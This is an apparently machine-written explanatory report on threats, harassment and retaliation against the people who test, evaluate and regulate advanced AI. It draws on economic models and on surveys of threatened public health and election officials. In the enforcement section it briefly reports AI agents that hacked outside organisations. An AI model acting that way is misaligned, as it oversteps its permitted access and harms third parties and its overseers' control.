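# Intimidation and retaliation against the people who oversee advanced AI

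## Who oversees advanced AI and how they can be driven out

Human oversight of advanced AI is the work of testing powerful AI models, judging whether they are safe enough to release, restricting them when they are not, and reporting dangers that others have missed. These are the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Software now does much of the testing, but people still decide what to test, what a result means and whether to raise an alarm. These people, the oversight staff, work at AI companies, outside evaluators and regulators. There are few of them, so it matters whether threats, harassment or punishment at work can push them out of their jobs or keep them quiet.

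### Safety staff, evaluators and regulators

Safety staff inside a company see a new model first. They try to make it misbehave, measure how much it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and report the results before executives decide on a release. Their main power is that a bad result can delay the release while engineers fix the problem, but someone else usually makes the final decision. In 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company's safety teams under a single vice-president for research and safety. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Chen wanted safety to be considered earlier and more directly in release decisions. Chen also wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made it harder than ever to coordinate work on safety.

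Olson (2026) estimated in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives the figure as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count uses no common definition of safety work, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

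Outside evaluators are organisations independent of an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. Some are nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others belong to governments. They can publish their findings or share them privately with the company and officials, but they cannot order anyone to act on them. They also generally depend on the companies for early access to models. Among government evaluators with public figures, the UK's AI Security Institute has the most resources, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before the public can use them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny".

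Regulators can compel AI companies to act. The strongest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the powers the Office gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can back these demands with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

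The Office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls, which Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes as new in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

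The European Commission's AI Office has few people to oversee advanced AI. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The two counts may come from different dates or include different posts. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

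### Where the pressure comes from

Intimidation means threats, harassment or punishing legal action intended to make someone stop or soften their work. Retaliation is narrower and means that an employer or other powerful body punishes someone for raising a concern or giving a judgement. The protection a person needs depends on who applies the pressure. Employment law may help someone facing dismissal, where a security guard would not, but it doesn't stop threats from an anonymous caller.

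Members of the public can send threats, turn up at a person's house, or publish a home address so that others can do the same (doxing). This takes almost no effort, and the targets tend to be people whose names are already public, such as the head of an agency or the lead author of a critical evaluation. A safety tester unknown outside the company has less to fear from strangers.

That tester has more to fear from an employer, who controls pay, promotion, references and often a large part of the employee's wealth. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have stopped former staff from criticising the company indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. One of them,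 Daniel Kokotajlo, stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, according to Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School. He spoke out anyway. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise did not change the law, so another company could try the same thing.

Governments and well-funded opponents work through budgets, appointments, lawsuits and election spending. A government can change an oversight body a great deal without threatening anyone, as CAISI shows. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing, after reports that it had been ordered to stop. Its director resigned in July after three months in the post, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)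 reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, according to ABC News, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. These events don't establish that anyone set out to punish the staff, but they do show that the sources of pressure overlap, because the government employs its own evaluators.

Private donors can put pressure on the people who write the rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman to discourage AI regulation. It targets politicians and affects oversight staff only indirectly. Such spending does not always succeed. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety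 PACs gain ground*, found that the PAC had reported no new donations in the quarter before the 2026 midterm elections.

### What pressure does to people

Attrition, the loss of staff through resignation, early retirement or dismissal, is the easiest effect to see because it shows up in personnel records and often in the news. But people leave for many reasons. 苗 counts six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI in about two years, among them Jan Leike and Andrea Vallone, who both went to Anthropic to do similar work. That is a loss to OpenAI but not obviously to oversight as a whole. Kokotajlo, who had also left, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very capable AI were being "increasingly marginalized" at the company, which is a reason to leave but far short of a threat. Leaving also doesn't always silence people, since some resign in order to speak. *AI safety shake-up*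 (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 with warnings about the risks.

Others stay and say nothing. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details the letter gave. That is what one would expect if the complaint was true, but it also makes the complaint hard to check. Employees who have not been punished themselves can also fall silent after seeing a colleague punished, which is known as a chilling effect. This effect is not universal in AI companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers openly pressing their own employers in the autumn of 2026.

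A third possibility is that the person stays and does the work but softens the judgement. An evaluator writes "moderate risk" where the results supported "high", or picks the gentler of two tests. The report still comes out on time, so there is no sign of the change in the personnel file or the publication list. The evaluator may not be fully aware of it. This could well be worse for public safety than a resignation, because people can at least see that a check is missing when a post is empty.

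Finally, fear can keep qualified people from applying at all. Nobody records their decisions not to apply, and a recruiter with few applicants cannot easily tell whether fear, low pay or having to move to Brussels put others off.

### Why a small team is vulnerable

Suppose 3 people leave a hypothetical team of 12 in the same year, and each replacement takes nine months to become useful, including hiring, notice and training. The team loses 3 × 9 = 27 person-months of work, about 19% of the 12 × 12 = 144 in a full year. If all three leave at once, each of the nine who remain must do a third more work for nine months to keep up. A department of 120 that loses three people in the same way loses less than 2% of a year's work.

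The share of a team's work lost to departures equals the number of departures per year times the months it takes to replace each person, divided by 12 times the size of the team. If a team of 12 loses three people every year and takes nine months to replace each one, it is short by 2.25 people on average. If intimidation doubles the departures to six, the team is short by 4.5 people and does the work of 7.5.

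Averages also don't show which expertise is lost. Suppose the 12 people form four groups of three, and one of the groups studies cyberattacks. If three people left at random, the chance that all came from the same group would be 4 in 220, or just under 2%. But someone who wants to suppress a finding about cyberattacks will target the people who produced it, and if all three leave, nobody remains who can defend the result or repeat the test.

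Some real posts have taken longer than nine months to fill. Applications to be lead scientific adviser at the EU AI Office closed in December 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the post was still empty in May 2025 despite "dozens of applications". A shortage of applicants therefore does not explain the delay. By the summer of 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. Noncompete clauses can also delay companies that hire from each other. Fortune (2025) described reported clauses at Google DeepMind that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months.

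The calculation leaves out that a team could reduce the loss by dropping its least important work, borrowing people from elsewhere or handing more of the testing to software. It also leaves out two things that would increase the loss: experienced staff have to train the newcomers, and overworked people are more likely to leave too.

### Where criticism and discipline end and intimidation begins

Oversight staff make mistakes, and other people are entitled to say so. A scathing review of an evaluator's methods, a protest outside a regulator's office and a campaign to repeal the law it enforces are all legitimate opposition, not intimidation. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun criticise the AI safety community, and safety researchers are not entitled to be spared this, even if they find it unpleasant. Opposition becomes intimidation when it threatens or harms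 people for their judgements instead of disputing the judgements themselves. An evaluator who hears "Your test is worthless" can respond by defending the test, but its quality has no bearing on a threat such as "We know where your children go to school".

Retaliation by employers is harder to identify, because the same act can be legitimate or retaliatory. A company may dismiss someone for poor work or for giving trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold, who favour strong protection for whistleblowers, accept that a law drawn too broadly could let disgruntled staff take technical secrets. One test is to ask how the employer would have treated someone who broke the same rule but had never raised a concern. If that person would have received a warning, but the person who raised the concern was dismissed, that points to retaliation. Outsiders can seldom apply this test, because the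 company holds the records and often cites confidentiality. One dispute of this kind is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Government decisions raise the same problem. Ministers and legislatures may cut a budget or reorganise an agency, and they may have good reason to keep a finding secret if it would help an attacker. In the letter, Senator Budd asks for publication where possible but accepts that advanced models raise real national security concerns. An order to stop publishing is retaliation if its purpose is to punish staff for an unwelcome result, but the order alone does not reveal its purpose.

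A justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who do not know the reasons for it, and a thousand lawful, angry emails can wear someone down as much as one illegal threat. Evidence that staff are afraid therefore does not by itself show that someone wronged them. Likewise, a death threat is still wrong even if it does not frighten the target.

### Why the evidence comes from other fields

AI oversight is too new and employs too few people for its own record to show how overseers are driven out. The EU's enforcement powers date from August 2026, and confidentiality agreements hide part of what has happened. Other fields have larger or longer records. Public health and election offices have thousands of officials, many of whom have faced threats from the public, while nuclear power, aviation and finance have decades of experience with employees who report danger. Those fields differ from AI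 in pay, job security and how easily a person can find similar work, so their results may not carry over. Each kind of evidence also has its own limits. Formal models show which threats ought to work on a person who weighs gains and losses, but not how many people behave like that. Surveys can record fear and the intention to quit, though many people who intend to quit never do. Departure records count the people who left and usually omit why. Complaint files leave out anyone who was too afraid to complain. Experiments can isolate a cause, but often with small stakes and volunteers whose careers aren't at risk. A case report proves that something can happen without showing how often it does. A protection may also bring in more reports, prosecutions or payouts while the people who spoke up still lose their jobs, so the number of reports doesn't show how many people stayed.

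## What theory predicts when judging or reporting can be punished

Someone who objects to what an organisation is doing can argue against it from inside or leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and asked which one people choose when a firm or a public service gets worse. Later economists worked out what a pressure group gains by threatening an official, and what happens to reporting when the accused can guess who reported.

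### Leaving instead of objecting

Objecting takes time, can anger the people in charge and works only if they listen. People who leave give up the benefits of staying. If objecting is hard and leaving is easy, the people who mind an organisation's decline most leave first, and it loses those who would have objected hardest. Hirschman applied this to public services such as schools. When parents can easily switch to private schools, the richest and most articulate go first, fewer people press the public school to improve, and it declines further. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people stay and complain for longer than they otherwise would.

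A simple example, which is not Hirschman's, shows how punishment can stop employees from speaking up. Suppose that speaking up about an unsafe practice does an employee 3 units of harm and has a one in five chance of ending the practice, while leaving does 30 units of harm. Speaking up is better than silence if the practice bothers the employee by more than 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 units. Leaving is the best choice only above about 34, so everyone between 15 and 34 speaks up. Now suppose retaliation doubles the harm from speaking up to 6. Speaking up is then better than silence only above 30, where leaving is better than either, so nobody speaks up. Nobody speaks up without retaliation either if the harm from leaving falls from 30 to 15.

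Personnel records could provide evidence against Hirschman's prediction that departures leave an organisation with fewer critics. They might show that people who had raised concerns left no sooner than colleagues in similar jobs, or that objections continued at the same rate after those people left.

The theory fits AI companies only loosely. A researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it releases, whereas a parent who changes schools escapes the bad teaching. Leaving also doesn't always end a person's oversight work or criticism, as Jan Leike's move to Anthropic and the public resignations of February 2026 showed. Hirschman later qualified the assumption that voice is always a burden. The protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings were a reminder that people sometimes seek out protest because it is fulfilling in itself. It would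 take a harsher punishment to silence someone who feels that way.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reassessment of Hirschman's argument, disputes that easier exit simply weakens voice. It argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. Many AI employees are in that last position, because a rival would hire them but they may first have to give up shares or wait out a noncompete clause.

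### How threats make bribes cheaper and officials worse

Colombian judges and officials working against the drug trade often received a message from the cartels in their first week: "Plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models that offer. The punishments it considers also include smear campaigns and legal harassment.

In the model, people of differing ability first choose between the private sector, where each earns an amount equal to their ability, and public office, which pays a fixed wage, w. The recruiter can see applicants' ability and hires the best. If people expect public office to be worth V to them, everyone with ability up to V applies, and the job goes to someone with ability V. Anything that makes the office less attractive therefore lowers the ability of the person who holds it.

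Once in office, the official meets a pressure group that wants a favour. The group offers a bribe, b, and threatens a punishment, p, if the official refuses. An official who grants the favour loses c, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. Accepting therefore leaves the official with w + b − c, and refusing leaves w − p. The official accepts if b ≥ c − p, so the group can offer one unit less in bribes for each unit it adds to the threat.

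Threats are costly because the group sometimes has to carry them out. Some officials cannot accept a bribe, either because they are too honest or because someone is watching them, and the group cannot tell in advance who they are. The group raises the threat until the extra cost of punishing those who refuse equals the saving on bribes to those who accept. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the first small bribe and the first small threat cost next to nothing, so an active group always uses both.

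The official ends up p below the wage w whether they refuse or accept. An official who refuses suffers the punishment p, and one who accepts receives c − p but bears the cost c. Able people foresee this and stay in the private sector, which lowers the quality of officials from w to w − p.

The table applies the model to invented figures. The wage is 100, granting the favour costs the official 30, and a bribe or threat of size x costs the group x²/30.

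| Situation | Bribe | Threat | Value of office, and ability of the official | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only, half of officials can accept | 30 | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Bribes and threats, half can accept | 15 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| The same, but threats cost the group half as much | 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Bribes and threats, one in five can accept | 24 | 6 | 94 | 24 |

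Threats halve the bribe in this example. They also halve the smallest favour worth pursuing, so groups that could not have afforded bribery without threats now try to influence officials too. In the last row, few officials are able to give in, so the group would have to carry out many of its threats, which makes them weaker. This supports rules that prevent any single person from granting the favour, such as requiring two separate teams to sign off a test result. Such rules protect people only if the group knows about them.

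Immunity from prosecution is another possible protection. In the model, its effect depends on the courts, because it shields honest officials from trumped-up charges and corrupt officials from genuine ones. Where courts are weak, the protection of honest officials matters more, and fewer groups can afford to buy favours. Immunity makes corruption more common where courts work well. In Argentina in 2002, banks found it easy to sue their regulators. The central bank's new president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because the central bank was struggling to attract distinguished professionals to its board, and resigned after Congress refused.

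Dal Bó and colleagues also show how the damage could reinforce itself if better officials enforce the law better and better enforcement makes threats harder to carry out. If the quality of officials falls below a tipping point, enforcement weakens, threats become easier, and the ablest remaining officials quit. Their replacements enforce the law less well, and the cycle repeats. A temporary crackdown on threats could then do permanent good by raising quality back above the tipping point.

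### What could refute the bribery model

Colombia shows that threats can drive officials from their posts on a large scale. In June 2002 the FARC guerrillas demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 of the 463 (48%) had resigned and two mayors were dead. This fits the idea that threats lower the value of office, but it doesn't test the bribery model's prediction about the quality of officeholders. Testing that would require comparing the mayors who left with those who stayed and with their replacements. If the replacements were just as able, the prediction would be wrong for Colombia. A different result would count against Hirschman's theory, which predicts that the most concerned people leave first, whereas the bribery model predicts that those with the best jobs waiting elsewhere do.

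Evidence on pay counts against part of the model. The wage drops out of the condition b ≥ c − p, so higher pay should attract abler people without changing how they behave once in office. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that higher pay changed how incumbents behaved but did not improve selection. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and criminal groups turned to violence against them. Dal Bó and colleagues' version of the model with courts can partly explain this, because an official caught taking a bribe loses the wage, so higher pay makes officials more expensive to bribe and threats more attractive to the group. It does not explain why higher pay failed to bring in better people. The finding suggests that raising pay at oversight bodies could make staff harder to corrupt but put them in more danger.

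Several of the model's simplifying assumptions probably matter little. For example, the group makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but Dal Bó and colleagues report that the results hold if the official can bargain. The assumptions about the outside job matter more. The model assumes that there are no threats in the private sector and that people hold office only for money, so nobody who could earn more elsewhere would apply. If government AI evaluators include people who turned down higher salaries at AI companies, the model omits their reasons for taking the job and may overstate how easily a threat would drive them out.

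For staff who can easily change jobs, the result depends on whether the punishment ends when they leave. Suppose the official in the table could escape any punishment by moving to an equally good post at a cost of 5. Raising the threat above 5 would then have no further effect, and the group would have to offer a bribe of 25 instead of 15. Threats of dismissal or a blocked promotion work roughly this way when a rival employer is hiring, but changing jobs may not end the danger from a stranger who has published someone's home address. Even when leaving protects the evaluator, it gives the group what it wants if its aim was to remove them, as the FARC aimed to remove the mayors.

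### How acting on a report can expose the reporter

Officials usually have to sign their decisions, but people may be able to report wrongdoing in secret. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) showed why secrecy may not be enough. Their model has three parties, such as a head office, a manager who may be breaking the rules, and an employee who knows whether the manager is.

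Suppose the head office never reveals who reported, but investigates whenever it receives a report and at no other time. The manager can then infer from any investigation that the employee talked, and can threaten in advance to retaliate if one happens. If the employee believes the threat and keeps quiet, no investigation follows, so this policy lets the manager silence the employee without ever having to retaliate.

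The remedy is for the head office to investigate some managers at random, even if no one has reported them, so that a manager under investigation cannot be sure that anyone talked. This method, called garbled reporting, also works in staff surveys, where software can add random noise to the answers.

Suppose a company surveys 100 employees and 10 of them complain about their manager. The software records all 10 complaints and also changes a random 20% of the other 90 answers into complaints, which adds 18. Each of the 28 recorded complaints then has a 10/28, or about 36%, chance of being real. Any employee with a complaint on record can truthfully point out that the software more likely than not added it.

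Deniability helps less if the manager is willing to punish everyone with a complaint on record. Speaking up still raises an employee's chance of having one from 20% to 100%. If a punishment of 8 was enough to silence people without noise, a punishment of 10 is enough with it, because speaking up then adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the expected punishment. Noise has a bigger effect on how hard the threat is to maintain. Without noise, the manager never has to carry out a threat that silences everyone. With noise, the software records about 20 complaints even if all 100 employees stay silent, so the manager must either punish about 20 people who did nothing or let everyone see that the threat was empty. Few managers could punish a fifth of their staff without wrecking the team or attracting attention.

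The company can still measure how common the problem is, because it knows how much noise it added. It takes the 28% of employees with a recorded complaint, subtracts 20%, and divides the result by the remaining 80%, which gives the true figure of 10%. But it cannot tell which complaints are real. A single record can justify a closer look at a manager but not a penalty, and some managers who did nothing wrong will face inquiries.

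### Testing garbled reporting

The theory predicts that garbling reports, which means adding noise to them, should bring in more true ones. This prediction is easy to refute if it is wrong. If the number of true reports doesn't rise, either people were not afraid of retaliation or they do not trust the noise. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) compared ways of asking in a laboratory and found that garbling drew out more information than direct questions. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues) found that garbling almost quadrupled reports of physical harassment at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh.

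In the laboratory, randomised response worked better than theory predicted. This older method asks people to add the noise themselves, for example by tossing a coin in private and answering "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth. In theory it is no better than a direct question, because a frightened person can ignore the coin and say "no". If everyone does that, a "yes" can no longer be attributed to the coin. With garbling, the software changes the answer afterwards, so nobody can opt out. Some participants in randomised response evidently followed the instructions even when doing so was against their own interest. Chassang and Zehnder also found a small but persistent bias from false accusations, so the corrected total can be slightly off.

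Random inspections might protect reporters in the same way, since an inspection would no longer prove that somebody had talked. Muço (2019) tested empirically whether random audits encourage people to report corruption, in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. Audits might also encourage reporting by making reporters more likely to be heard, so a rise in reports would not by itself show which effect mattered.

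Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, give a reason for caution about waiting for several complaints before acting, which looks like a simpler way to protect each person who complains. In their model, witnesses risk retaliation, and the authorities add up the accusations to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence. If a conviction brings severe punishment, the reports can become almost worthless as evidence and offences become frequent. Offenders act in a way that makes one witness less likely to have something to report when another does, and a witness who expects no support from others has less reason to risk retaliation.

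### Garbling in a small AI safety team

Garbling works well only with many responses. In a team of 12 where one person complains, 20% noise produces about three recorded complaints on average. But if nobody complained, the software would still record three or more 44% of the time, so the company could learn very little from one survey of a team that size. It could pool several teams or repeat the survey, but pooling hides which manager is the problem and repetition takes time.

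Garbling is harder to apply to the content of a safety report. Software can flip a "no" to a "yes" on a question about harassment, but it cannot so easily invent a convincing memo saying that a particular test of a particular model was cut short. If only three people knew about the test, the memo would also expose them as the possible sources. An AI company could garble the answers to standard questions, such as whether anyone has pressed an employee to change a result, and then investigate them by other means. In the theoretical model, the head office is also honest and wants to know the truth. If the company's leaders are accused, someone outside the company, such as a regulator, would have to collect the answers and add the noise.

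An employee who could join a rival tomorrow at the same pay has little to fear from dismissal, so the theory predicts that such a person would report even without garbling. If people with good offers elsewhere stayed silent, fear of dismissal would be a less likely explanation. Their silence would suggest that they fear punishments a new job does not undo, such as a lawsuit or the loss of shares already earned, or that they believe nobody would act on the report. Garbling could help against a lawsuit if the recorded answer was the only evidence. It would not help an employee who expects the company to ignore the answer, and random investigations might strengthen that expectation if staff saw that they led to nothing.

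## Surveys of threatened public health and election officials

In theory, a threat will drive people out of their jobs if it harms them more than leaving would. Researchers have mostly had to ask officials how many of them receive threats and how the threats affect them. They have surveyed two groups in the United States several times. Public health officials became targets during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they recommended or ordered masks, business closures and limits on gatherings. Local election officials became targets after the 2020 presidential election, which Donald Trump and his allies falsely claimed was rigged.

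### How often people harassed health departments

Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, analysed a survey that the national association of local health officials sent to 2,430 health departments between October 2020 and February 2021. One person answered for each department, either its head or a stand-in. Of the 583 departments that answered, 335 (57%) reported at least one type of harassment in response to COVID-19 since March 2020.

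| Type of harassment | Departments affected | Departments where leaders were a target |
|---|---|---|
| General backlash on social media | 296 (51%) | 194 (33%) |
| Hostile messages to individuals, without a direct threat | 230 (39%) | 173 (30%) |
| Coordinated demonstrations online | 95 (16%) | 55 (9%) |
| Threats to someone's safety or their family's | 88 (15%) | 55 (9%) |
| Demonstrations in public places | 60 (10%) | 33 (6%) |
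| Doxing | 51 (9%) | 42 (7%) |
| Demonstrations at a home or other private place | 14 (2%) | 12 (2%) |
| Vandalism of public property | 14 (2%) | 4 (1%) |
| Vandalism of personal property | 7 (1%) | 7 (1%) |
| Other | 16 (3%) | 12 (2%) |

Insults were much more common than threats, but about one in seven departments reported a direct threat to someone's safety. In 33 of those 88 departments, the threats targeted only other staff or the department as a whole. Doxing mostly targeted leaders.

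Newspapers give a different impression. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* draws on press articles about events from 2020 to 2023 and counts 28 violent threats from the public but only eight cases of harassment on social media. In one case, a man wrote to a sheriff asking for weapons and a venue for a duel with a public health officer. Newspapers are more likely to report a threat like that than routine insults on Facebook.

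Ward and colleagues also report a total of 1,499 harassment experiences, which is the number of boxes that respondents ticked, not the number of incidents. Each department could tick ten types of harassment for each of three targets: its leaders, its other staff and the department itself. A director who received 200 abusive emails would tick one box, and a single Facebook campaign against the director and the department would be ticked twice. The number of incidents is unknown and could be far higher.

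The 57% is a share of departments, although *Insights from the front line*, a later article on health workers in Iowa, quotes it as a share of workers. A department counts as affected even if only one of its employees was harassed. If each employee had an independent 4% chance of being harassed, about 56% of 20-person departments would have at least one case.

### What officials said about their work

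Ward and colleagues used news reports and other public sources to collect first-hand accounts from officials who had left their posts or might have to. People sent one Midwestern official messages saying they were watching, followed the official's family to a park and photographed the children. The official began to wonder whether the job was worth it and resigned in November 2020. In the West, people accosted another official's children at school and his wife at the grocery store because he had closed restaurants and required masks. He lost his job the same month, after ten years. Another Midwestern official, who stayed, said he had come back to his home town to practise medicine and could not understand how he had become a "villain" there.

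Some of the pressure came from other parts of government. One official in the West said that the state had threatened to withdraw funding, which would have ended contact tracing and the rest of the local COVID-19 response. Other officials complained that politicians ignored their expertise, or that they had to defend rules they had no authority to change. When Ward and colleagues asked 30 health officials at a conference about these themes, at least 90% said of each one that they had experienced it or seen it happen to a colleague. But those 30 had chosen to attend the session, so they may have had more of these experiences than most officials.

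At the University of Delaware, Horney, Harjivan and colleagues (2023) surveyed public health staff in the autumn of 2020 and again in the summer of 2021 for *Threats to public health workers*. Of the 85 people from 23 states who answered both times, 32 (38%) said that they or someone in their agency had received political threats. Some described requests to change data to make it look better or support lifting restrictions. Others said that leaders had released data the staff considered poor. There is a similar danger that people who evaluate AI will soften their results under pressure, but the survey did not measure how many public health staff gave in.

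The same respondents described harassment by members of the public. One had moved house after receiving threatening packages. Another said someone who objected to masks had coughed on and then insulted her. Several wanted to distance themselves from public health work because of harassment that included people following them home.

### Harassment and mental health

The largest survey came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation* (Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports answers collected in March and April 2021 from 26,174 people who had worked at state, tribal, local or territorial health departments in 2020. Since the start of the pandemic, 23.4% had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their work, and 11.8% had received job-related threats. *US Adults’ Beliefs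 About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* cites surveys that found a higher rate among leaders, with about 40% of public health workers in leadership positions reporting harassment. This is consistent with strangers mostly targeting people whose names they know.

Of the workers who felt bullied, threatened or harassed, 59.0% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in the two weeks before the survey, compared with 30.0% of the others. These figures come from a short screening questionnaire, not diagnoses. The difference was similar between workers who felt overwhelmed by their workload or by balancing work and family (45.4%) and those who did not (14.7%). Symptoms were also more common among workers who could not take time off (51.5%) than among those who could (27.9%).

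The link does not prove that harassment caused the symptoms, because people who worked the longest hours and dealt most with the public may have had more of both. *Workplace Violence and the Mental Health of Public Health Workers During COVID-19* (2023) adjusted for some of these differences using the April 2021 survey. According to HealthDay's *One in three public health workers bore the brunt*, workers who had experienced threats, bullying, harassment or stigma were still 31% more likely to report PTSD symptoms after the researchers accounted for illness, bereavement and other sources of stress, compared with 97% in the simple comparison above. The two figures are based on different definitions of harassment, but the gap suggests that other strains explain a good part of the link. Symptoms may also make people more likely to notice or remember hostility, and a survey taken at a single point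 in time cannot rule this out.

The CDC repeated the survey in March 2022. *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation* found PTSD symptoms in 53.3% of those who had received job-related threats, down from 61.8% a year earlier. The decline does not show that the same people recovered, because those with the worst symptoms may have left their jobs or not replied.

### Yearly surveys of election officials

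The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that argues for more spending on election security, has surveyed local election officials every year since 2021. In its *Local Election Officials Survey* (2021), 17% of officials said they had received threats because of their job, and 32% said they had felt unsafe because of it. The share who reported threats was 17% again in 2022, 11% in 2023, and 14% in both 2024 and 2026.

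From 2023 the Center also published a broader figure, the share of officials who had experienced threats, harassment or abuse.

| Year | Officials invited | Responses used | Threats, harassment or abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,974 | 852 | 30% |
| 2024 | 11,678 | 735 | 36% |
| 2025 | 8,491 | 858 | 38% |
| 2026 | 8,760 | 834 | 32% |

The 2023 figures come from the Brennan Center's survey of that year, and the 2026 figures come from its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). An article by the Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, *Local Election Official Survey Shows We Have More Work to Do* (2026), gives 38% for 2026, but that is the 2025 figure. The Brennan Center's original 2024 slides gave 38%, based on 928 responses. The Center later found an error in how it had weighted the answers, and its corrected slides give 36%, based on 735 responses.

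The rise from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2024 may partly reflect a change in method. Benenson Strategy Group, an outside polling firm, ran the surveys through 2023, and the Center's own researchers took over in 2024. The firm had worked for Democratic campaigns, according to WHYY's *1 in 5 local election officials say they’re likely to quit*, but of the officials who answered in 2022, 26% were Democrats, 30% Republicans and 44% independents.

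The fall from 38% to 32% is larger than sampling error would normally produce, given margins of about 3 points, but it does not necessarily mean that officials were safer. The 2024 questions asked whether officials had "ever" experienced these things because of their job. If the Center kept that wording, the share could not fall among officials who stayed in their posts, but it could fall overall as new officials replaced those who left. If 16% of officials had left between the two surveys, with harassed officials leaving at the same rate as others, and their replacements had no such experiences, the share would have dropped by 0.16 × 38, or about 6 points. Fewer departures would have produced the same drop if harassed officials were more likely to leave. A different mix of respondents could also explain the fall.

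The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) found that 14% of election officials said they had been threatened. Of those, 65% had received threats in person, most often at the office. In 2024, 45% of officials who had received threats had not reported them to law enforcement, and in the Brennan Center's 2025 survey the share was nearly two in five. Police records would therefore miss many of the threats.

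Some harassment is not what people usually consider a threat. In Shasta County, California, the clerk Cathy Darling Allen found a surveillance camera at the back entrance that poll workers used during the 2022 primary. The Brennan Center's *Poll of Election Officials Shows High Turnover Amid Safety Threats* reports that she feared for her staff.

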